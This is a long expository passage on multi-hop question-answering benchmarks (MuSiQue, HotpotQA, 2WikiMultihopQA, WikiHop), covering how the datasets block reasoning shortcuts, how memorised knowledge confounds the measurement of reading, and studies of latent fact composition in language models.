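The single-paragraph model scores 33 points lower on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA, and 28 points lower than on 2WikiMultihopQA. The MuSiQue abstract summarises these differences as a 30-point drop. The gap between people and the best model is 28.2 points on MuSiQue, compared with 9.6 on HotpotQA and 3.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

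The single-paragraph model scored 32.8 points lower on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA, and the otherwise similar model that selects several paragraphs scored 27.6 points lower. This only weakly supports the prediction that models unable to combine facts should lose more. The second model may also have used shortcuts on HotpotQA, or MuSiQue may be harder for other reasons, such as its longer reasoning chains. People also scored 6.5 points lower on MuSiQue.

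The relative scores are also mixed. A model that selects one paragraph gets 87% of the score of a model that selects several on HotpotQA, 76% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 68% on MuSiQue. But the DiRe score is 92% of the several-paragraph score on HotpotQA and about 80% on the other two. MuSiQue is harder than 2WikiMultihopQA but, by this measure, no better protected against disconnected reasoning.

Adding the unanswerable twins separates the models much more clearly. In MuSiQue-Full, a model scores zero on a pair unless it identifies which version has an answer. The single-paragraph model's F1 on the test set falls from 35.7 to 2.3, while the several-paragraph model's falls from 52.3 to 34.8. Part of this difference comes from the single-paragraph model's design, since a model that reads one paragraph can hardly detect that another is missing.

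The results by number of hops roughly match the original argument. A model that splits each question and answers the parts in order got an F1 of 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop. Treating F1 as a probability gives 0.76, 0.78 and 0.73 per step, so *p*ᵏ with a nearly constant *p* describes the decline quite well. A Longformer model that answers the whole question at once stayed around 42 at every length, as one would expect from a model that skips to the last step. Easier last steps in longer questions might also explain this, but Huang and colleagues later found that removing the first document hardly affected a fine-tuned model on three- and four-hop questions, which also suggests skipping.

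### What each step contributes

To see which parts of the pipeline matter, Trivedi and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with one part changed at a time:

| Version | One paragraph | No question | All paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished MuSiQue | 32.0 | 3.4 | 42.3 |
| Without the filter in step 3 | 59.2 | 8.6 | 60.6 |
| Random split into training and test data | 85.1 | 69.5 | 87.3 |
| Distractors from all of Wikipedia | 41.7 | 12.4 | 50.3 |

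A model that reads all the paragraphs scores 1.4 points higher than one that reads a single paragraph when the questions are unfiltered, and 10.3 points higher when they are filtered. This is better evidence than the comparison with HotpotQA that the filter removes multi-hop shortcuts, because most of the design stays the same. It is still imperfect, since a language model wrote the unfiltered questions and people wrote the filtered ones.

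The split between training and test data has the largest effect, and it has little to do with hops. With a random split, a model that is not given the question scores 69.5 F1. This problem arises because composed questions reuse the same parts, so a random split would put many of those parts in both the training and test data. One single-hop question can appear in up to 100 multi-hop questions, and the finished dataset has only 4,132 different final answers.

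MuSiQue draws its distractors from its own pool of paragraphs, which removes another clue to which paragraphs are supporting. A model that was not given the question could identify the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4 when the distractors came from all of Wikipedia, but its F1 was zero when they came from this pool. It scored 67.6 on HotpotQA and 92.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA, so the supporting paragraphs in those datasets must differ noticeably from the distractors. The effect of the number of distractors is less clear. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that 20 paragraphs leave less room for shortcuts than 10, but with distractors from MuSiQue's pool, the single-paragraph model scored higher with 20 (32.0) than with 10 (28.0).

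### Shortcuts that the filter misses

A filter removes only the shortcuts its model can exploit. WikiHop's filters had the same limit, since they targeted only the regularities that Welbl and colleagues had counted. Trivedi and colleagues ran MuSiQue's filter again on the development questions, using models trained on the finished dataset, and 21% of the second sub-questions and 12% of the first ones failed the filter. A more capable model would probably reject more, especially under the part of the condition that requires the model to be unable to answer without the text.

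A filter can also make a dataset artificially hard for one type of model. MuSiQue's filter used Longformer, which is a transformer, so the dataset might mainly contain questions that transformers get wrong. To check, the researchers tested the older recurrent network that Yang and colleagues had used as HotpotQA's baseline. It got 51.0 F1 on HotpotQA and 13.6 on MuSiQue, so the difficulty isn't specific to transformers.

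### Templates in 2WikiMultihopQA

2WikiMultihopQA relies on fixed question forms instead of a filtering model. A program generated its 192,606 questions from templates and database facts about Wikipedia subjects. As *ConRAG* (2026) explains, compositional questions join two facts, (*e*, *r*₁, *e*₁) and (*e*₁, *r*₂, *e*₂). The paragraph on *e* must mention *e*₁, and the paragraph on *e*₁ must mention the answer *e*₂. Inference questions merge the two relations using one of 28 logical rules. Under a rule that a father's father is a grandfather, for example, a question could ask for a grandfather although the texts mention only fathers.

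The other two types are comparisons and bridge-comparisons. A bridge-comparison requires a bridge step for each of the two things it compares. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), which introduced the dataset, derived its comparison templates from HotpotQA's comparison questions. It discarded templates that led to single-hop questions, or to comparisons that may need one paragraph or both, depending on what the text says. It also used distractors about the same type of subject as the necessary paragraphs.

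These precautions nearly eliminated the word-overlap shortcut. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering* (2023) looks for overlap between a question and the five words on either side of its answer. By its criterion, 56 of 5,791 bridge questions (1%) in 2WikiMultihopQA have this shortcut, compared with 151 of 715 (21%) in a subset of HotpotQA. The paper adds that no dataset prevents models from choosing an answer by its type. MuSiQue's filter does work against that shortcut, though, because a masked sub-question still indicates the answer's type.

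A model that is not shown the question scores 50.1 F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA, far higher than on HotpotQA. Comparison questions may account for much of this. The answer to many of them is one of two names, so a model that recognises the two supporting paragraphs can guess right about half the time.

Fixed templates may also make long questions easy to recognise. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) reports that reasoning models got every hop right on 94–100% of bridge-comparison questions but on only 50–68% of simple comparisons. It attributes the high scores to surface patterns familiar from pretraining. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.308 when connecting the steps of bridge-comparison questions, compared with 0.976 for simple comparisons. But the two studies used different models and tasks, and a model may find an answer easily while struggling to write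 out the steps behind it.

### Training models to need the evidence

Other researchers kept HotpotQA as it was and changed how models learn from it. In *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a RoBERTa model to be confident only when the text contains the supporting evidence as well as the answer.

For examples without enough evidence, they gave the model the answer sentence alone, the answer sentence with irrelevant text, or one necessary paragraph with an irrelevant one. For examples with enough evidence, they used the model itself to find the supporting sentences. Starting from the answer sentence, the procedure repeatedly adds the sentence *S* that maximises

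P(*A* | *Q*, *E* ∪ {*S*}) − P(*A* | *Q*, *D* ∖ (*E* ∪ {*S*})),

where *A* is the answer, *Q* the question, *D* the passage and *E* the sentences chosen so far. A sentence scores well if the model is confident with the chosen set and unsure without it. On the training data, this found 87% of the sentences that people had marked as supporting facts, and 61% of its choices were correct.

Penalising a model's confidence on examples without evidence also lowers its confidence on examples that have it. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a second output layer to answer from insufficient evidence, and trained the main output to differ from that layer's output.

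The full method reached 70.21 F1 on HotpotQA's development set, compared with 66.42 without either kind of evidence example. On the 1,653 questions that a single-paragraph model gets entirely wrong, it reached 44.57, compared with 40.75. Both gains are 3.8 points. If the method worked mainly by suppressing shortcuts, one would expect a larger gain on the second set, where single-paragraph shortcuts fail.

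A more direct sign is the trained model's score of only 32.61 F1 when it had to answer from one paragraph at a time, compared with 68.65 for the single-paragraph baseline. But the training also teaches the model to assign low confidence to some well-supported answers. Min and colleagues found that about a third of HotpotQA's bridge questions need only one paragraph, and the method treats that paragraph as insufficient.

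Dua, dos Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Context Pair Selection for Multi-hop Question Answering*, changed how a model selects its two paragraphs. An ordinary selector estimates how likely a pair is to be the right one, given the question, and can do so from a few of the question's words. Their selector instead picks the pair *c* that maximises

P(*q* | *c*) × P(*c* | Ψ),

where *q* is the question and Ψ is the set of all possible pairs. The first factor is the probability of generating the whole question from the pair, and the second measures how well the two paragraphs go together. One question asks when the university represented by the VCU Rams, a basketball team, was founded. A false paragraph about Dartmouth matches the word "founded" but does not help to explain why the question mentions VCU.

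| HotpotQA | Ordinary selector | Generative selector |
|---|---|---|
| Right pair, original documents | 95.3% | 97.5% |
| Right pair, with false documents | 91.4% | 96.3% |
| Answer F1, original documents | 79.5 | 81.9 |
| Answer F1, with false documents | 76.0 | 80.1 |

Jiang and Bansal's false documents lower the ordinary selector's F1 by 3.5 points and the generative selector's by 1.8. (Another table in the paper gives the ordinary selector 96.3% with false documents, but the text matches the lower figure.) The second factor may account for some of the improvement, because it can rule out an odd pair without using the question.

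On WikiHop, the correct pair ranked first 97.2% of the time, up from 96.8%, and exact match rose from 72.8% to 73.5%. Scoring every pair also takes much more computation as paragraphs are added, since 10 form 45 pairs and 20 form 190. Dua and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work for questions that need more than two documents, which include many of MuSiQue's.

### Newer models on MuSiQue

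Models have since caught up with the human scores on MuSiQue. *REALHOP* reports that on 790 MuSiQue questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 87.3%, Gemini 3.6 Flash 88.7% and Qwen 3.7 Max 86.1%. GPT-4o got 62.6% on a subset of these questions. The human F1 of 78.0 isn't strictly comparable with these percentages. Exact-match scoring gives much lower results, such as the 54.86% that Yun and colleagues report for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

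The best scores may be close to the highest achievable, because some questions are faulty. A manual check of 80 sampled questions excluded seven, including one that asks which county borders Bancroft's county, although several do. The three newer models averaged 94.9% on the remaining 73.

The same study removed the evidence for one step at a time. As a control, it removed an equal amount of other text. The averages for the three models were:

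| | All text | Other text removed | Evidence for one step removed | Removals that stopped a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% | 27.4% |
| HotpotQA | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% | 16.6% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% | 17.0% |

The last column covers only questions that a model had answered correctly with all the text. On MuSiQue, the model still answered nearly three quarters of these correctly after supposedly necessary evidence was removed. MuSiQue does better than the other two datasets, but the test gives it a slight advantage by removing whole paragraphs from it and only the marked sentences from the others.

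Models can answer some questions without the supporting text because they remember the facts. MuSiQue seems less affected by this than the older datasets. In *LastingBench* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B got 9% exact match on MuSiQue without any text, compared with 24% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 26% on HotpotQA. Other questions may remain answerable because the same fact appears in another passage. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026), a language model judged that the other retrieved passages still answered the sub-question in 15% of the steps where a search had missed the marked paragraph.

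*REALHOP* also rebuilt the questions to find out how much of the problem comes from memory and how much from weak distractors. It first gave the people and things in each question invented names and rewrote the evidence. It then added complete chains to wrong answers, each with one relation that does not match the question. For example, if the question asks about a manuscript by someone's son, the text also describes one by his nephew. On the 73 sound questions, the newer models averaged:

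| Version | Accuracy | Removals that stopped a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9% | 23.3% |
| Invented names and rewritten evidence | 93.0% | 57.9% |
| With false chains as well | 82.8% | 91.3% |

The 57.9% figure overstates how much the models needed the earlier steps. Removing the evidence for the last step also removes the answer, an invented name that no model can recall from memory. Last-step removals make up about 41% of the total, given the mix of two-, three- and four-hop questions. If they always stopped the model, removing the evidence for an earlier step did so only about 29% of the time. With false chains, the same calculation gives about 85%. MuSiQue's distractors are therefore still too weak to make current models depend on the earlier steps, even when the models can't answer from memory.

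The false chains lowered accuracy far more in older models. GPT-4o's accuracy on the same questions fell from 68.5% with invented names to 16.4% with the false chains added, while Gemini 3.6 Flash's fell only from 94.5% to 89.0%. The newer models can usually follow the intended chain when the text contains no shortcut, but the original MuSiQue often contains one.

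## Language models that already know the facts

WikiHop and HotpotQA were designed for models that get their facts from the supplied documents. Current language models have usually been trained on Wikipedia and many other texts about the same subjects. Better distractors and balanced answers can't stop a model from producing an answer it learned in training.

### Five ways to reach India

The query about the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai gives away the first hop by naming the city. The gardens are also known as the Pherozeshah Mehta Gardens, so suppose the query used that name instead: (Pherozeshah Mehta Gardens, country, ?). One document places the gardens in Mumbai, and another places Mumbai in India. A language model could reach "India" in at least five ways:

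| How the model gets the answer | Shortcut if the claim is about reading? | Shortcut if the claim is about reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads both facts and combines them | No | No |
| Reads that the gardens are in Mumbai, remembers that Mumbai is in India, and combines the two | Yes, for one hop | No |
| Remembers both facts and combines them | Yes | No |
| Remembers that the gardens are in India | Yes | Yes |
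| Links the name Pherozeshah Mehta with India because they often appear together | Yes | Yes |

A model reads if it takes its facts from the documents, and it reasons if it combines separate facts, wherever they came from. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, make a similar distinction between recalling information more or less unchanged and deriving it through intermediate steps. They note that accuracy can't show which of these produced a correct answer.

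Removing all the documents rules out the first two rows of the table, and excluding names that appear together in training text makes the last two unlikely. A model can't remember invented facts, so it has to read them or exploit some other cue.

### Answers with and without documents

Small models can answer a fair number of questions from memory. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, answered about a quarter of the HotpotQA questions in *LastingBench* without being given any text. Larger models tend to answer more this way. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested this on single-fact questions with nanochat, a family of small models whose training text is public. On SQuAD, supplying a passage multiplied the smallest model's accuracy by 4.4 and the largest model's by only 2.6, because the largest could answer more questions from memory.

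Tests without documents can also underestimate what a model has memorized. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) removed the retrieved text from a question-answering system and found that a model may hold information it doesn't state outright, so it also measured the model's best guesses. On KILT, a collection of tasks based on Wikipedia, the model could give most of the system's correct answers without retrieved text. KILT includes single-hop tasks, so this result doesn't measure multi-hop questions separately.

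Documents still make a large difference on HotpotQA. *KScope* (2025) sorts a model's knowledge by whether its answers to a question are consistent and whether they are correct. Supporting text increased the share of consistently correct answers on every dataset tested, and the increase was largest on HotpotQA. The models evidently didn't remember many of the answers, but they could have used the text by taking a single-paragraph shortcut instead of following the intended chain.

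When Huang and colleagues removed the first-hop document from MuSiQue questions, they also checked whether Qwen2.5-7B already knew the missing fact, by asking it the first sub-question without any text. This separates the recall of one hop from other shortcuts. Accuracy on two-hop questions changed as follows:

| How the model answered | First fact unknown | First fact known |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 26.0% → 20.8% | 33.6% → 33.3% |
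| After writing out its reasoning | 40.3% → 14.8% | 40.2% → 30.0% |
| Directly, after fine-tuning on MuSiQue | 63.9% → 36.2% | 57.5% → 52.2% |

The fine-tuned model lost 27.7 points when it had not memorized the missing fact but only 5.3 when it had. The simplest explanation is that it recalled the fact from memory, as in the second row of the earlier table. Huang and colleagues report that models use memorized facts even when instructed to use only the supplied text.

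Memory does not explain all of the fine-tuned model's correct answers, because the model still answered 36.2% of the questions correctly without the document or, apparently, the fact. Some of these correct answers must come from weak distractors or other cues. Others may come from facts the model knew but did not produce when asked the sub-question, since a model can miss a question in one wording and answer it in another.

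### Language models on WikiHop

*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, a master's thesis from January 2026, tested five small language models on WikiHop without training them on it. The models had between 2 and 14 billion parameters. The procedure had five steps:

1. Phi-3-mini, one of the five, turned each query into an ordinary question. "Occupation cao chong" became "Which was the occupation of Cao Chong?"
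2. A version of Phi-3-mini that accepts longer texts summarised the documents, aiming for fewer than 500 words.
3. The model under test chose a candidate directly. Software prevented it from producing anything that wasn't on the list.
4. The same model commented on this choice and argued for the candidate it now thought correct.
5. It considered the first choice and the comment, then gave a final answer.

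Phi-3-mini finished only 330 of the 1,000 summaries, so the results cover those questions:

| Model | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 12.7% | 33.0% |
| Phi-3-medium | 13.6% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17.7% | 28.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.9% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 37.7% |

The language models' first answers are barely better than guessing, which gets 11.5% on WikiHop's test set. The best final score is only about two points above the 38.8% from always picking the candidate that was most often right in training. That comparison is a little unfair to the language models, which didn't have WikiHop's training answers.

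The low scores are also poor evidence of what the models know. In the thesis's test on HotpotQA's comparison questions, the same models received the two necessary paragraphs and two answer options, but their first answers were right only 48.3% to 59.7% of the time. Since this is close to chance even with the evidence supplied, the models probably had trouble with the format. Once they could comment on their answers, they scored 80.7% to 89.5%.

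According to the thesis, the weak first answers on HotpotQA suggest that the models had probably not been trained on those questions. But a format that stops a model from using the text could also stop it from using its memory. Summarizing may also have affected the WikiHop scores, since some document sets exceed 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a 500-word summary may leave out the sentence needed for the answer. The reported WikiHop results don't include a run without documents, so they don't show how much came from reading. A useful test would be to run a leading model of late 2026 without documents on both the original and masked versions of WikiHop.

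### Combining remembered facts without shortcuts

If a model answers a two-hop question without documents, it may have combined two remembered facts or used a direct link between the name in the question and the answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to isolate the first possibility. "Latent" means the model answers without writing out any steps.

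One test query asks for the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, so her name and "United States" appear together in many texts. A model could give the right answer without knowing when she was born or where the 1984 Games took place.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded queries whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. Companies rarely publish their training data, so this filter has to rely on public collections of text instead. Two entities that never appear together in the public text could still do so in a company's private data, so the filter lowers the risk of a shortcut but can't eliminate it.

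They also removed queries whose answers a model might guess. For example, the United States has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country, so it is a good guess whoever the query is about. They removed queries with partial matches between names too, since a university's name, for instance, may contain the name of its city.

A model can fail a two-hop query because it doesn't know one of the facts, which reveals nothing about its ability to combine them. The study's main measure, latent composability, allows for this:

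composability = P(two-hop query right | both single facts right).

The results depended on the type of bridge entity. When it was a country, the best models combined the facts more than 80% of the time. When it was a year, as in the Johansson query, they did so about 6% of the time. GPT-4o combined the facts 7.6% of the time when it answered directly and 92.8% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning.

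The study also found traces of the bridge entity inside the models more often for query types with higher composability, which supports the view that the models took the intermediate step on those queries. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that models bypass this step on queries prone to shortcuts, and that removing direct shortcuts cuts performance by nearly a factor of three.

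Scores on unfiltered questions are much higher. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B on MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops. Among the two-hop questions for which it could recall both facts, the model got 609 right and 420 wrong, a composability of 59%. The same calculation gives 41% for both three-hop and four-hop questions. MQuAKE's questions cover different relations, so shortcuts may not explain the whole difference from GPT-4o's 7.6%, but a filter aimed at shortcuts can clearly change the scores.

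The same study checked the order in which entities appear inside the model. A language model processes information in a series of layers, and a technique called Patchscopes can turn the state at one layer into text. If the model worked through the hops in order, the bridge entities should become readable before the answer. On four-hop questions, the answer became readable in Llama-3-8B at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6.

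Liu, Liu and colleagues interpret this as an early, intuition-like recall of the answer, which later layers select. An association between the subject and the answer could produce such a signal. The bridge entities were also readable and could still have affected the final choice, so the model didn't necessarily ignore them. On two-hop questions, the type that makes up HotpotQA, the order was as expected.

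### Whether composition depends on pretraining

Filtering real questions can't fully control what a model saw in training. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled this by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave facts such as a birthday and an employer, and named one friend and one enemy. A two-hop question might ask when someone's friend was born.

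The training text included both single facts and two-hop statements about one group of people, but only single facts about a second group. With ordinary biographies alone, the models answered up to 97% of the single-fact questions about the second group but only about 1% of the two-hop questions. Increasing the model's size from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference.

Karmim and colleagues then tried nine ways of adding two-hop information about the first group. The best raised accuracy to 76% on people in that group whose two-hop questions had not appeared in fine-tuning. Accuracy on the second group stayed at 1% to 2% with all nine methods. They conclude that pretraining has to include a person in two-hop contexts before a model can combine facts about that person without writing out the intermediate steps.

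Even the 76% may not reflect composition. The successful formats stated facts such as the birthday of someone's friend without naming the friend. A model could memorise that statement as a single fact and repeat it when asked, which is the fourth route to India. Accuracy stayed at 2% with only statements that named the friend. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the models learned associations specific to each person rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

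The conclusion seems too strong for larger models. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models including Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. Because one fact was invented, no training text could have linked its subject directly to the answer. Some models can therefore combine facts without writing out the steps, though unreliably.

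These experiments concern facts stored in a model's weights. Combining facts from supplied documents is a different task, and Karmim and colleagues note that failures with stored facts don't carry over to facts in the prompt. For WikiHop, the experiments imply that a correct answer given without the documents is weak evidence of reasoning. If the subject and the answer often appeared together in training, the model may not have combined any facts to reach it.

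### Invented and recent facts

One way to rule out memory is to ask about events that happened after a model's training. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, made more than 10,000 questions from Wikipedia's coverage of events in 2024, each with four options. They tested three models trained on earlier text:

| Model | No text | Retrieved text | Further training on the articles | Training on questions |
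|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 65.4% | 32.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.8% | 67.2% | 32.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Instruct | 32.6% | 75.3% | 39.2% | 88.4% |

Random guessing scores 25% on the questions about new events. Two of the models scored close to that without text, so they had almost no useful knowledge of the events. On QASC, an older set of science questions where guessing scores 12.5%, the same models scored 34% to 46% without text. Retrieved text raised scores on the new events by about 40 points, which is good evidence that the models used it.

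It is much weaker evidence of multi-hop reasoning because a single retrieved passage could contain everything needed for the answer. Language models wrote each question from one passage of at most 200 tokens, while the search supplied passages of up to 1,000 tokens.

The last column is even more surprising, because those models had no documents when they took the test. DeepSeek-R1 wrote their training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, but both worked from the same descriptions of events. The training questions may therefore have revealed facts needed for the test. The models may also have learned to spot the right option by its wording, as the no-context baseline did with names on WikiHop. Using new facts prevents models from recalling answers from earlier training, but it doesn't remove cues from the questions.

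Recent facts also stop being a useful test once newer models have trained on them. Events of 2024 were new to Llama 2 but are training material for a model released in late 2026. Invented facts last longer, provided that nobody trains on the benchmark. The invented facts in *CRiT-QA* ruled out recall, since both models tested without text scored zero. They also lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about eight points when it had the necessary paragraphs, but some of that drop may come from awkward rewriting rather than from the model being unable to rely on memory.

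Newer models lose less when they can't rely on memory. The invented names and rewritten evidence in *REALHOP* lowered the average score of three 2026 models by only about two points. A model's ability to recall a fact therefore doesn't mean it can't find the same fact in a document.

Researchers can also keep facts out of the model instead of changing the questions. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained models on text with the names removed, so that they would learn language without learning facts about particular people and places. On SQuAD without passages, an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters got 39.7%, and its counterpart trained on anonymised text got 1.9%. When passages were available, the anonymised training also made models better at predicting whether their answers were right. Researchers could test such a model on WikiHop with the real names in place, and its score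 would depend very little on recall.

### Background knowledge as part of reading

People use background knowledge whenever they read. Someone who reads that a footballer was born in Kraków doesn't need a second document to know that Kraków is in Poland. Writers leave such facts out because they expect readers to know them. On this view, it is wrong to penalise a language model for knowing geography, and a test that forbids the use of such knowledge measures an artificial skill.

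This objection is a convincing reason not to count all recall as a failure. The DiRe probe can wrongly count an answer as disconnected reasoning when the model combined one supplied fact with one it remembered. Even the intended chains in WikiHop assume some knowledge, such as the fact that a city in an Indian state is in India.

When a model answers from memory, its score measures something other than reading. A model that has memorised more of Wikipedia will score higher even if it is no better at using documents, and *NanoKnow* suggests that this advantage grows with model size. Two models with the same score may also perform very differently on a company's internal files or yesterday's news, where memory is no help, so someone choosing a model for that work needs to know how well it reads.

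The reply seems stronger for WikiHop than for reading in general, because its designers dropped every question whose answer appears in the subject's own article. They wanted models to find the answer in other documents, and answering from memory defeats that purpose. A fair compromise would be to allow background knowledge but report results separately for facts the model has already learned and facts it hasn't, as Huang and colleagues did for the first hop.

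Cases where a document contradicts facts a model has memorized need separate treatment. If a document said that Mumbai is in Pakistan, a well-informed person would suspect an error. A model that answers "India" may have discounted the document's claim for the same reason, or it may not have used the document at all. Invented names avoid this ambiguity because they have no real-world answer that could conflict with the document.

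### What written-out reasoning adds

Written reasoning often raises models' scores on multi-hop questions, but the gains vary widely. Huang and colleagues found that on MuSiQue it raised Qwen2.5-7B from 28.6% to 36.2% and Llama-3.1-8B from 36.4% to 44.6%, but the larger Qwen2.5-14B only from 37.1% to 39.2%. Fine-tuning helped more, raising Qwen2.5-7B to 58.1% without written steps. Pan and colleagues report that, across 20 benchmarks, the gains from written reasoning were largest in mathematics and symbolic logic and often very small on knowledge-heavy tests.

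Two-hop questions about known facts seem to be an exception, judging by GPT-4o's rise from 7.6% to 92.8%. Once the model has written "1984", it can use the year as if it were in the question, so it no longer has to find both the bridge entity and the answer in one step without writing anything down.

Writing out the reasoning can apparently also make a model depend more on the evidence. When Qwen2.5-7B didn't know the first fact, removing the document that contained it lowered accuracy on two-hop questions by 5.2 points when the model answered directly and by 25.5 points when it wrote out its reasoning. On four-hop questions the effect disappeared, and accuracy with written reasoning was 24.3% with or without the document.

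The written steps don't reveal where each fact came from. "Mumbai is in India" looks the same whether the model read it or remembered it. One remedy is to ask the model to cite a document or quote a passage for every step. The dialectic thesis reprints an example in which a model has to name the genre of a band's record label. The model correctly links the Crush Tour to Bon Jovi and Bon Jovi to Island Records, then gives the accepted answer, "jazz". But the passage it quotes for the last step only describes an album by an English jazz act, which doesn't establish the label's genre. The thesis also notes that models sometimes cite sources that don't exist.

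MIRAGE, a method that the thesis adapts to pick out relevant sentences, checks the model's predictions instead of its own account. For each word *y*ᵢ of the answer, it can measure

*m*ᵢ = KL( P(*y*ᵢ | question, documents, earlier words) ‖ P(*y*ᵢ | question, earlier words) ),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another, taken here over all the words that could come next. If *m*ᵢ is large, the documents changed what the model was about to write. MIRAGE then looks for the words in the documents that caused the change.

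If a model learned in training that Mumbai is in India, "India" may be its most likely answer with or without the document on Mumbai, so *m*ᵢ would be small. This would show that the model didn't need the document, though it could still have read it. If an invented country replaced India in the document, the model would have to get the name from the text, and a correct answer should produce a large *m*ᵢ.
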